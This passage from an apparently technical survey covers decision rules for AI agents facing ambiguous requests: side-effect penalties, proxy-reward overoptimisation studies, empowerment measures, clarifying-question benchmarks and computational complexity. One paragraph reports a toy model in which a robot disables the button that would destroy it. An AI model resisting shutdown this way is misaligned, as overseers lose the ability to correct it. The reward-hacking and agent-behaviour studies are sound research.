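Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. They compare the current state with the state the world would be in if the agent had followed the baseline from the start. A task that would take n steps from the first state and n′ from the second is worth γ^max(n, n′), which in a deterministic world is the smaller of γⁿ and γ^n′. The agent loses credit for making a task harder than it would be under the baseline, and gets no extra credit for making one easier. This creates the same incentives as relative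 reachability, an earlier penalty on losses alone. They also prove that in a deterministic world, an agent with this bonus and no other reward can't do better than follow the baseline.

The minimum here is over two situations for the same task. The bonus is an average across tasks, so this is again close to the expected value rule, with equal credences and no credit for gains above the baseline.

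They tested the idea in small grid worlds against two other agents, one with no bonus and one rewarded for being able to return to its starting state. The figures are side effects per episode, except in the sushi column, which shows how often the agent interfered.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
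| Future tasks, no baseline (exact) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline (exact) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline (neural network) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The bonus for being able to return works only when the task can be done without any irreversible step. In the box world, the agent has to move a box to reach the goal, and it can't get back to its starting state whichever way it pushes. Since it loses the bonus either way, it pushes the box into a corner, which is quicker. In the coin worlds, each coin disappears when the agent collects it, so the bonus fails there too.

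The exact method ran out of memory with three coins. The neural network was less reliable but still caused far fewer side effects than the agent with no bonus. These worlds are tiny, and each one isolates a single kind of mistake.

Krakovna and colleagues also criticise the stepwise baseline in attainable utility preservation, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the agent looks ahead, it incurs a penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to close the door. Comparing outcomes with the world in which it never opened the door does give it a reason. The designer must still choose the baseline policy, and even "doing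 nothing" can be hard to define for an agent in the middle of something.

### Rewards correlated with the written one

The correlated-proxies study by Liu and colleagues goes in the other direction, from an explicit set of readings to a penalty. The readings are all the reward functions that have a correlation of r with the written one. We can put them on one scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Each of them then has the form

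r × (written reward) + √(1 − r²) × U,

where U is some function on the same scale that is uncorrelated with the written reward.

If we treat the new policy's departure from the reference as an arrow of length √χ², its component in the direction of the written reward is m, the policy's average written reward. By Pythagoras' theorem, the perpendicular component has length √(χ² − m²). In the worst case, the part of U perpendicular to the written reward points directly against this component, which gives the lower bound described earlier, r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

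Occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), an earlier method by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, uses a similar penalty. On the same scale, ORPO maximises m − √(1 − r²) · √χ². It penalises the whole departure, including the part that raises the written reward, whereas the new formula penalises only the rest. The strength of the penalty relative to the written reward is √(1 − r²)/r in the new method and √(1 − r²) in ORPO. At r = 0.9 these are 0.48 and 0.44, but at r = 0.3 they are 3.2 and 0.95. ORPO's penalty therefore grows much less than the new method's as the written reward becomes a poorer guide.

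Liu and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated tasks, each with a flawed written reward for training and a "true" one for evaluation:

- Traffic: self-driving cars merge onto a motorway. The written reward counts speed where the true one counts commuting time.
- Pandemic: the agent sets lockdown rules. The written reward leaves out political costs.
- Glucose: the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient. The written reward measures the cost of treatment and the true one the risk to health.
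- Tomato: the agent waters plants in a grid. The written reward adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- Language model: a reward model with 70 million parameters supplies the written reward, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

In the results, zero is the reference policy's score.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, new method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, new method |
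|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

In two of the tasks, the new method's worst case was better by a factor of more than 70, but it earned less true reward than ORPO in three tasks. Some of the improvement came from better estimating how far a policy departs from the reference policy, which both methods must do. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's estimator for longer, ORPO's worst case rose to −8.8 for glucose and to −1.1 for tomatoes, slightly better than the new method's. The longer training increased the total time for the glucose task from about 7 hours to 37.

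In the language-model task, they also tried averaging an ensemble of five reward models. This improved on the reference policy less than either penalty did.

All the worst cases in the table are below zero. A policy that copied the reference would have scored zero on the measure the new method is meant to maximise, so training fell short of the best available policy in all five tasks. The reported worst cases are also incomplete, because Liu and colleagues left out situations that the reference never visited. The correlation puts no limit on how bad the reward could be if a policy reaches those situations.

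The choice of r matters. In four of the tasks, Liu and colleagues trained a policy at each of nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 13 of the 36 policies earned more true reward than the reference policy. In each task, the policy they chose using the worst-case score, which doesn't require knowing the true reward, was one of those 13. They also suggest minimising the largest regret over the possible values of r, but didn't test this.

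The variant limited to known features has a practical advantage because its worst-case reward is a short list of weights that a designer can inspect. In the traffic task, most of the weight was on the gap between cars, which suggests that the written reward needs work there. The advantage depends on having sensible features, and Liu and colleagues say that choosing them for the glucose task would take medical expertise.

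### What people could still achieve

Attainable utility preservation and the future-task method both measure what the agent could do next. If an assistant could restore any deleted file from a backup that nobody else can open, neither method would register a loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead measure what people could achieve. Their robot models how people would act under various goals, but it forms no beliefs about which goals they hold.

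For each person and each possible goal g, the robot estimates C_g, the probability that the person would reach the goal, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

log₂ Σ C_g^ζ, with ζ above 1.

Someone who can reach any one of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. Under the axiom that matters most here, moving some probability of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases a person's power, so each goal's contribution must grow at an increasing rate as C_g rises. Under another, discounting all goals equally never changes which of two situations gives more power. Together with the other axioms, this means that each goal contributes C_g raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. With that value, the measure is −log₂ k if a person has no influence and chance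 picks one of k outcomes with equal probability, compared with log₂ k if the person has full control over which outcome occurs.

Suppose there are four possible goals. In one situation, a person is certain to achieve either of the first two if they pursue it, but cannot achieve the others. In another, they have a 50% chance of achieving whichever goal they pursue.

| Rule | Two certain goals | Four even chances |
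|---|---|---|
| Power with ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Expected value, equal credences | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nash product, equal credences | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0.5 |

The Nash product and maximin favour evenness across goals, while Heitzig and Potham's measure favours unevenness. They reason that a person who is certain to reach whichever of two goals they choose decides what happens, while a person with a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four they choose leaves much to luck. That makes sense for someone who has yet to choose a goal, but it fits readings of a request less well, because the person has already chosen. If the person meant a goal other than the two that are certain, being able to reach those two doesn't help.

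The measure favours Pareto improvements, because a person's power rises whenever any goal becomes more attainable. But it depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Krakovna and colleagues raised this kind of objection to empowerment, an older measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, which may not change if the agent destroys one possibility and creates another. Likewise, an assistant could delete the complete record and offset the loss with a new ability that nobody wants. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides up the goals, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge. If the list of goals includes twenty ways to arrange folders and one way to keep a record, the measure will depend mostly on the folders.

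The robot accounts for fairness in how it combines different people's power. The formula is −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is each person's power in bits and ξ is positive, and it has the same form as a soft minimum. If everyone has 1 bit and ξ = 2, taking one person's only bit outweighs any gain to three others, however large. This aversion to inequality is easier to justify between people than between readings of a goal.

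Heitzig and Potham have so far analysed only simple models. In one, a robot faces a person who makes a mistake 10% of the time, and it asks for confirmation once before obeying. In another, the robot usually lets the person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because losing the robot would permanently reduce what the person can achieve. Disabling that button is a serious drawback if the robot's model of people is wrong.

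They also suggest a compromise, in which the robot learns about people's actual goals and replaces the plain sum over possible goals with an average weighted by the probability it assigns to each goal.

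## What changes if the meaning can still be learned?

So far the assistant has acted on fixed credences, but an agent often learns more about what someone meant before it has to choose. In a small example from Jessica Taylor's minimax proposal, there are two readings and three possible outcomes, and the agent first sees a signal that points to the intended reading 75% of the time.

| Outcome | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
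|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 5 |
| x3 | 3 | 3 |

One plan is to follow the signal, choosing x1 if it points to reading 1 and x2 if it points to reading 2. If reading 1 is intended, this plan is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75 on average, and by symmetry it is worth the same if reading 2 is intended. The compromise, x3, is worth 3 either way. With equal credences and a baseline of zero, all three rules therefore select the plan of following the signal. Maximin requires only the signal's reliability to select it, so Taylor saw a way for a cautious agent to learn what people want without assuming how probable each reading is at the start.

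Now suppose the signal points to reading 1, and the agent applies its rule afresh with a credence of 0.75 in that reading. Under the expected value rule, it still picks x1, which averages 3.75 against 3 for x3. Under maximin, it returns to x3 whatever its credence, because x1 could be worth 0. Under the Nash product, it picks x1 with probability q and x3 otherwise, which gives gains of 3 + 2q under reading 1 and 3 − 3q under reading 2. The product (3 + 2q)^0.75 × (3 − 3q)^0.25 is largest at q = 0.375.

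| Rule, applied afresh after the signal | Choice if the signal points to reading 1 | Average value under either reading, judged in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | x1 | 3.75 |
| Nash product | x1 (37.5%) or x3 (62.5%) | 3.28 |
| Maximin | x3 | 3 |

An agent that reconsiders under maximin or the Nash product does worse on average than one that keeps to the plan, whichever reading is intended.

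### Keeping to the plan

Decision theorists call this time inconsistency. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain how it arises under worst-case rules by imagining two games against a bookie who picks the probabilities. In the first game, the bookie picks before the agent observes anything, so the observation is evidence about the pick, and the agent should plan in advance. In the second, the bookie picks after the observation, and the agent should decide afresh. What a person meant by a request is usually settled before the agent sees any further evidence, so the first game seems to describe a choice among readings better.

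The two approaches agree if the set of probabilities is "rectangular", meaning that any beliefs the agent might hold after one observation can be combined with any it might hold after another. In Taylor's example, a rectangular set would have to allow for a signal that always points to the wrong reading. An agent using maximin would then choose x3 from the start. It would be consistent, but the signal would be useless to it.

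A narrower range of credences helps more. If the agent uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and allows credences from 0.4 to 0.6 in reading 1, the signal raises that range to 0.67 to 0.82. At worst, x1 is then worth 3.33, so the agent sticks with its plan.

The other remedy, choosing a plan once and committing to it, has drawbacks. A quarter of the time the signal is wrong and the agent ends up with 0, which maximin would have avoided. If x1 were worth −1 under reading 2, and x2 −1 under reading 1, following the signal would still average 3.5, but after seeing the signal the agent would knowingly take an action that causes a loss under one reading. The plan also depends on the estimate of 75%. If the signal is right less than 60% of the time, x3 is better, and a committed agent can respond to learning this only if its plan allowed for it.

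A further difficulty is that Taylor's guarantee requires the system to start with everything its designers know. If they have already seen the signal, the system chooses x3, as an agent deciding afresh would. Taylor saw no clear way to let the system learn from such evidence without weakening the guarantee.

A group may also be able to choose either before or after some uncertainty is resolved, and the timing can affect its choice. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, shows that if a group's rule is Pareto optimal and the timing makes no difference, the rule must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) adds that for two people, the rules with this property are exactly the utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

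### Giving more weight to better predictions

Parties who disagree about the facts can also gain from a plan that depends on what the agent will observe. In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it.

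A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the cake can't achieve this, because the colour doesn't affect either utility. The weights have to change. The general result, which Critch (2017) derived in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, is that a Pareto-optimal policy gives party i the weight

wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations so far).

Here wᵢ is the party's starting weight, and Pᵢ is the probability the party assigned to what the agent has observed, given the agent's actions. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red, the weights become 0.45 and 0.05. Giving Alice everything then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting the cake scores 0.5 × 20 = 10.

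The proof uses the fact that the robot can choose between policies by lottery. The pairs of expected utilities it can achieve therefore form a convex set, and every Pareto-optimal pair maximises some weighted sum, w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]. That sum is also the expected utility of an agent who thinks a coin with probabilities w₁ and w₂ has decided whether it is in Alice's world, with her utilities, or in Bob's, with his. Such an agent would update the two probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observed more, which gives the formula. If the parties have the same beliefs, their weights never change relative to each other, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

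Critch stresses that the process resembles Bayesian updating but means something different. When the cake turns out to be red, Bob has lost a bet and may want to renegotiate, but nobody concludes that the robot should have been serving Alice all along. The theorem also assumes that each party already knows what the other believes and still disagrees.

The resemblance is closer with readings. The signal that points to reading 1 has a probability of 0.75 if reading 1 is correct and 0.25 if reading 2 is correct, so seeing it changes equal weights to 0.75 and 0.25. Under the expected value rule, these weights are the agent's updated credences.

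The theorem also applies to maximin and the Nash product. If an agent uses either rule to choose a Pareto-optimal plan in advance, and keeps to it, it later makes the same choices as an expected-value agent with some set of starting weights. The rules differ only in how they set those weights. For the Nash product with lotteries, the weights are proportional to pᵢ/gᵢ, the credence in a reading divided by its gain under the plan. In the original shared-drive example, this gives the complete-record reading about 41% of the weight, although the assistant's credence in it is 10%.

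### What is a question worth?

Suppose the person who wanted the shared drive tidied can be reached and will answer truthfully. After asking, the assistant would delete old files for a gain of 10 if the goal is to free up space, sort them into folders for a gain of 6 if it is to make them easy to find, or label them for a gain of 2 if it is to keep a complete record. We can treat asking as another option and subtract its burden from the gain under every reading. Leaving lotteries aside, the largest burden the assistant would accept depends heavily on which decision rule it uses.

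| Rule | Score without asking | Score with a free answer | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Maximin | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Nash product | 4.10 | 6.94 | about 1.9 |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Surprisingly, learning the answer has no value under maximin, the most cautious rule. The best possible gain under the complete-record reading is 2, and labels already achieve it. Asking can't raise the worst case, so the assistant won't ask if doing so has even a tiny drawback, although the answer might show that it could safely do much more.

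Under the expected value rule, a robot sees a reason to ask only if it keeps the readings separate instead of storing just their mean penalty. In the earlier lava example, the shortcut saved 3 at a mean penalty of 2, so crossing was worth 1 on average. The robot is 90% sure the lava is harmless. If it could ask first and cross only if the lava was harmless, it would average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is 1.7 more than crossing without asking, so an answer is worth 1.7.

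*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a related result about a robot that can act at once, do nothing, or leave the decision to a person whose preferences it is learning. If the person is fully rational, the robot always leaves the decision to them. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want.

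### When free information does harm

A free answer cannot lower the expected value of the best plan, because the agent can ignore it. The same holds for maximin and the Nash product as long as the agent judges whole plans in advance against a fixed baseline. The guarantee fails when the agent applies either rule again after each answer.

Suppose the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to want storage space or a complete record, and a folder is equally likely to hold videos or contracts. The first script compresses videos, a gain of 10 for space, and backs up contracts, a gain of 10 for the record. The second backs up videos and compresses contracts, for gains of 1. If the assistant can't look in the folder, it runs the first script under every rule, because the expected gain is 5 under each reading.

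If the assistant looks in the folder and finds videos, the first script serves only the space reading and the second serves only the record reading. Under the Nash product, the assistant tosses a fair coin, as it does with contracts, and its average gain under each reading falls to 2.75. Under maximin, it runs the first script only one time in eleven, and that average falls to about 0.91. By looking in the folder, the assistant has split one decision into two, much as Jenny did when she took her choices separately. Under the expected value rule, it runs the first script whatever it finds.

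Grünwald and Halpern give a starker example, in which a worst-case rule makes an agent's predictions worse after an observation. The agent must predict a quantity that is 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0, after observing something whose connection to that quantity is completely unknown. Before looking, its best plan is to predict 1 whatever it sees, which would be wrong a third of the time. After looking, every probability from 0 to 1 is possible, so under the worst-case rule it tosses a coin and is wrong half the time. *When Ignorance is Bliss* points out that the harm is greatest when the original probability is close to 0 or 1, because the agent then gives up a nearly certain prediction.

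### Asking about side effects

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) studied which features of its surroundings a cautious robot should ask its user about. The robot sorts features into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It treats the unsure ones as forbidden until the user says otherwise. It can ask the user only once, about at most k features.

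The robot first discards features that no optimal plan would change, whatever the user allowed. For each possible question, it then imagines an adversary who decides which features the user would permit it to change. A question's regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking about something else, and the robot picks the question with the smallest maximum regret. For example, if closing a door takes only one extra step, permission to leave it open is worth little, so the robot asks about a carpet that blocks its shortest route.

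In 1,500 simulated trials on a small grid with ten carpets, the method always found the question with the smallest maximum regret, and was faster than an exhaustive search. A simpler greedy method did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few features. Using a shortcut to choose the question doesn't make the robot less safe, because the robot still changes nothing without permission. A later paper by the same three researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, has the robot ask about as few features as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

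*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined questions with the kind of cautious planning that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had tested in Lavaland. The agent repeatedly asked which of several reward functions led to the best behaviour in a set of grid worlds, and updated its probabilities after each answer. Until it had learned enough, it planned using either the worst case across a sample of reward functions or their average minus the variance.

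Early on, the cautious agent often gave up large rewards. It stopped doing so at about the same time that an agent maximising the average reward began to behave optimally, once both had nearly identified the true reward function. Subtracting a small multiple of the variance worked better than taking the minimum. However, the comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward function, and Liampas acknowledges that people would find them much harder to make.

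### When do current agents ask?

Most tests of language models find that they ask too few clarifying questions. Liu and colleagues summarise one study in which ten models were consistently biased against asking, increasingly so in longer conversations, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details. Results from ordinary use are a little better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

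How much a clarification helps depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at set points during the task. On one benchmark, when the goal was missing, at least one of three attempts succeeded in 78% of cases if agents received it a tenth of the way through, but in only 39% if they received it at seven tenths, about the same as never receiving it. Supplying missing details about inputs helped until roughly halfway.

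Agents that received information about inputs nine tenths of the way through a task did worse than agents that received none, succeeding 25% of the time rather than 33%. The argument that free information can't hurt assumes that an agent can ignore what it can no longer use, so this result doesn't contradict it. In a separate test of 300 sessions where agents could ask questions themselves, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question about halfway through on average, which was too late to get most of the benefit when the goal was unclear.

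Asking more questions doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that performance on software tasks often levels off or declines as the number of questions rises, partly because the answers add irrelevant material. Its authors trained a model to favour questions that matter to the task and that users can answer. The model matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model for each question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, as estimated by a second, fixed model. This is close to valuing each question by the information it brings.

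Agents also rarely ask about unclear rules, although asking could prevent harm. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 20 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context, on 48 tasks with full or incomplete instructions. They estimated the potential benefit of asking by assuming that every agent that asked would then do as well as with full instructions. The success rate would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

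Agents that weren't given the constraints still completed 77.5% of the tasks, but broke the unstated rules in every task they completed. It's harsh to fault an agent for breaking a rule nobody mentioned, but an assistant working on a shared drive can face unmentioned rules too. If "keep a complete record" isn't among the readings of its goal that the assistant considers, it sees no value in asking whether it may delete old files.

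## Can the rules be computed when there are very many readings?

The shared-drive example has three readings, but a longer request could have thousands. Suppose a request contains ten ambiguous terms, such as "tidy", "old" and "the team", each with three possible senses. If every combination is possible, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 readings. With twenty such terms, it has about 3.5 billion. This growth worried the LessWrong commenter who suggested maximising a sum of logarithms. Another participant replied that planning problems already have exponentially many plans, so a system that can plan should be able to handle this many readings.

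The reply is only partly right, because planners don't score every plan. A robot with 100 states and four actions in each has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, deterministic policies. An ordinary planning program finds the best one without listing them, because the total reward is a sum over steps. Whether a similar shortcut exists for readings depends on the rule and on how the readings are related.

### Planning with a long list

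Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by its visit frequencies. The frequency f(s, a) is how often the agent expects to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value of a policy under a reward function r is then Σ r(s, a) f(s, a). The frequencies have to be consistent with each other, since the agent can't leave a state more often than it arrives there. For every state s′,

Σₐ f(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s, a).

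Here α(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, γ is the discount factor, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. All of this is linear in f, so finding the best policy for one reward function is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the possible frequencies form a convex set whose corners are the deterministic policies. For the robot, a linear programme with 400 variables and 100 equations replaces a search through 10⁶⁰ policies.

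The expected value rule needs only one such problem, with the mean reward r̄, however many readings went into the mean.

Maximin adds one variable, t, for the worst gain:

maximise t, subject to gᵢ(f) ≥ t for every reading i.

Each gain is linear in f, so this is still a linear programme, with one more constraint for each reading. Even 59,049 constraints are manageable, and usually only a few of them affect the answer. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, treat the problem as a game between a planner who picks policies and an adversary who picks cost functions. Their algorithm keeps a short list of policies and a short list of cost functions, and solves the small game between them. It then adds each side's best reply and repeats until neither side can improve. When the adversary picks readings instead, its best reply is the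 reading under which the current plan does worst, and the planner's is the solution to an ordinary planning problem. On a robot path-planning task, this was at least ten times faster than solving the whole linear programme, but the lists are not guaranteed to stay short in general.

The Nash product requires maximising Σ pᵢ log gᵢ(f), with one logarithm per reading. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, so a program that keeps improving its plan can't get stuck at a second-best one. In one method, Frank–Wolfe, the program computes the current gains, gives each reading the weight pᵢ/gᵢ, and solves an ordinary planning problem for the weighted sum of rewards. It then mixes a little of the solution into its current plan and repeats.

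In the shared-drive example, suppose the program starts with folders. The weighted sums are 1.18 for deletion, 1.00 for folders and 0.65 for labels, so the program mixes in some deletion. When the chance of deletion reaches about 4%, deletion and folders both score 1.00, and the program stops at the Nash choice. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) uses the same kind of single-reward planning step to handle concave objectives. *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (2019) tests learning methods on a sum of logarithms for users who share a cellular base station.

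For a list of 59,049 readings, working out what each option is worth under each reading is a bigger obstacle than solving the problem afterwards. If a language model took one second per judgement, comparing four options under all the readings would take about 66 hours.

### Where the problem becomes hard

For minimax regret, the planner must first find the best achievable value under each reading, which means solving 59,049 planning problems. It then solves a linear programme much like the one for maximin.

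The problem becomes much harder if the designer gives ranges for the rewards instead of a list. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, prove that minimising the largest regret is then NP-hard, so every known method can become impractically slow on large problems. They also give efficient methods for favourable cases.

Maximin is easier to compute than minimax regret when each reward is known only to lie between a lower and an upper limit. Visit frequencies are never negative, so the worst reward function sets every reward to its lower limit, and the agent only has to solve one planning problem. If the agent measures gains from a baseline policy, the worst case depends on the plan, but the problem is still a linear programme. Under minimax regret, the adversary also picks a rival policy to compare with the agent's. It sets rewards low where the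 agent goes and high where the rival goes, so the worst reward function depends on both policies. With 400 uncertain rewards, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations of lower and upper limits.

Regan and Boutilier deal with this by starting from a few constraints and repeatedly adding the one that the current plan violates most. They needed relatively few constraints, but finding each one could take a long time because the search had a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. Allowing fractional values made the search faster but removed the guarantee of reaching the exact answer, although the rewards they found were close to the worst.

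A finite list of readings doesn't make the computation easy if the agent has to use a deterministic policy that depends only on its current state. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that minimax regret is NP-hard under this restriction when the models can differ in how actions work as well as in their rewards. They show that a program that always found the best policy could also solve a standard logic problem known to be hard.

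Lutz and colleagues mainly study agents that prepare a few policies and pick one when they learn which model is true. Across their test problems, adding a second policy reduced the largest regret more than adding any later one, often to nearly zero. The shared drive example shows the same pattern. With one plan and no lotteries, the smallest possible maximum regret is 6. If the assistant prepares both deletion and folders, and the person explains the request just before it acts, the largest regret is 1. An assistant that expects an answer may therefore need only a few plans, even if the request has thousands of readings.

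The Nash product also has a hard version, in which the designer maximises the average of the product within each run instead of the product of average rewards. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) shows with a small example that the two can favour different policies. One policy gives the first of two users 1 and the second 0 half the time, and does the reverse otherwise. Another always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. The first policy has the higher product of average rewards, because both averages are 0.5. But in every run one of the users gets nothing, so the product within each run is always zero, and the second policy has the higher average product.

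Maximising the product of averages is a concave problem and easy to solve. Maximising the average product is hard to approximate closely, even in environments where nothing is random. Fan and colleagues prove this by considering an agent that hands out indivisible items one at a time, which makes the task an allocation problem already known to be hard. The best policy may also have to depend on what each user has received so far. Their learning method takes this into account and beat several simpler methods in two simulated environments, but it is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

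The Nash product rule for readings uses average gains, so it is one of the easy cases, but only because it allows lotteries. Suppose a designer dislikes the 4% chance of deletion and insists on one definite plan. The assistant can compare three options directly, but with hundreds of files, each of which can serve only one reading, it faces the same problem as the agent handing out items. Under maximin, this is hard even with two readings. If each file is worth the same to both readings, but some files are worth more than others, the assistant has to divide a set of numbers into two groups with totals as equal as possible, which is also NP-hard.

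### Ten terms, thirty judgements

The values are much easier to work out if the value of an option is a sum over the ambiguous terms. Suppose v = v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀, where vⱼ depends only on the sense of the jth term. Ten terms with three senses each then require 30 judgements per option, and the assistant can find the value under any reading by adding up ten of them. At one second per judgement, the judgements for four options take two minutes.

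For some rules, the assistant doesn't have to go through the combinations. The average of the total is the sum of the ten averages. If the senses vary independently, so that every combination is possible, the minimum of the total is also the sum of the ten minimums. The Nash product depends on the logarithm of the total, which can't be split into a sum over the terms. Suppose each of two independent terms is equally likely to contribute a gain of 1 or 9. The total gain is then 2, 10, 10 or 18. Its average is 5 + 5 = 10 and its minimum is 1 + 1 = 2. Its Nash product is about 7.7, but each term on its own has a Nash product of 3, and adding these gives only 6.

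A computer can take 59,049 logarithms almost instantly, but taking 3.5 billion for every option is slow. The assistant can avoid this if the values are round numbers. For example, if each of twenty terms contributes a whole number from 0 to 10, the total has at most 201 possible values. The assistant can add one term at a time, keeping track of the probability of each total, and at the end average the logarithms of the totals, weighted by probability.

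The soft minimum does split up, because the exponential of a sum is a product. If the senses are independent,

−β log E[exp(−Σ vⱼ/β)] = Σ (−β log E[exp(−vⱼ/β)]),

where E is the credence-weighted average. A designer who wants a rule between the average and the minimum can therefore have one that still accepts Pareto improvements and is nearly as cheap as either. With the Nash product, the designer has to do more work.

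These calculations assume that each word's sense adds separately to an option's value. The minimum also requires the senses to be independent, but the average doesn't, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the senses are related. Suppose "old" can mean "superseded" only if "reports" means "drafts". The worst senses of the two words may then be impossible together, in which case adding their minimums makes the option look worse than it is under any actual reading. Values often can't be added this way, though. Deleting the wrong files is worse if the assistant has also misunderstood whom to notify, because nobody will ask for the files back in time. Even the average then requires going through the combinations of senses.

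Planning over time raises the same issue. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) considers an adversary who sets the unknown quantities in a planning problem. If the adversary's choice in one part of the problem doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere, choosing once for the whole task is equivalent to choosing again at every step, so a planner can work step by step. Readings rarely have this independence, since someone who says "old" presumably means the same thing for every file.

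The two versions of the cautious robot in Lavaland require different kinds of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that taking one minimum for the whole path is no longer an ordinary planning problem, though a linear programme can solve it. Taking a minimum at each step keeps the problem ordinary, because the robot can first give every square its lowest sampled reward and then plan as usual.

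For some infinite sets of readings, the worst case has a formula, so the readings don't have to be listed. One example is the ball of weights that turns maximin into an impact penalty.

### Drawing readings at random

When the readings have no helpful structure, the assistant can sample them at random in proportion to its credences and ignore the rest. This works well for estimating an average. If an option's values all lie between −10 and 10, the average over 4,553 sampled readings has a standard error of at most 0.15, whether there are thousands of readings in total or billions.

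A similar result holds for maximin, which is more surprising. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, consider convex problems with one constraint for each possible situation, and often infinitely many situations. They draw N situations at random, solve the problem for those alone, and ask how often the solution would fail elsewhere. Let d be the number of decision variables, e the share of situations in which failure is tolerable, and b the chance of an unlucky sample. It is enough that

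N ≥ (2/e)(d + ln(1/b)).

For readings, the solution is a plan and its worst gain in the sample, t. With probability at least 1 − b, the readings under which the plan gains less than t have a total credence of at most e. If d = 100, e = 0.05 and b is one in a million, the formula gives 40 × (100 + 13.8), or 4,553 samples, however many readings there are.

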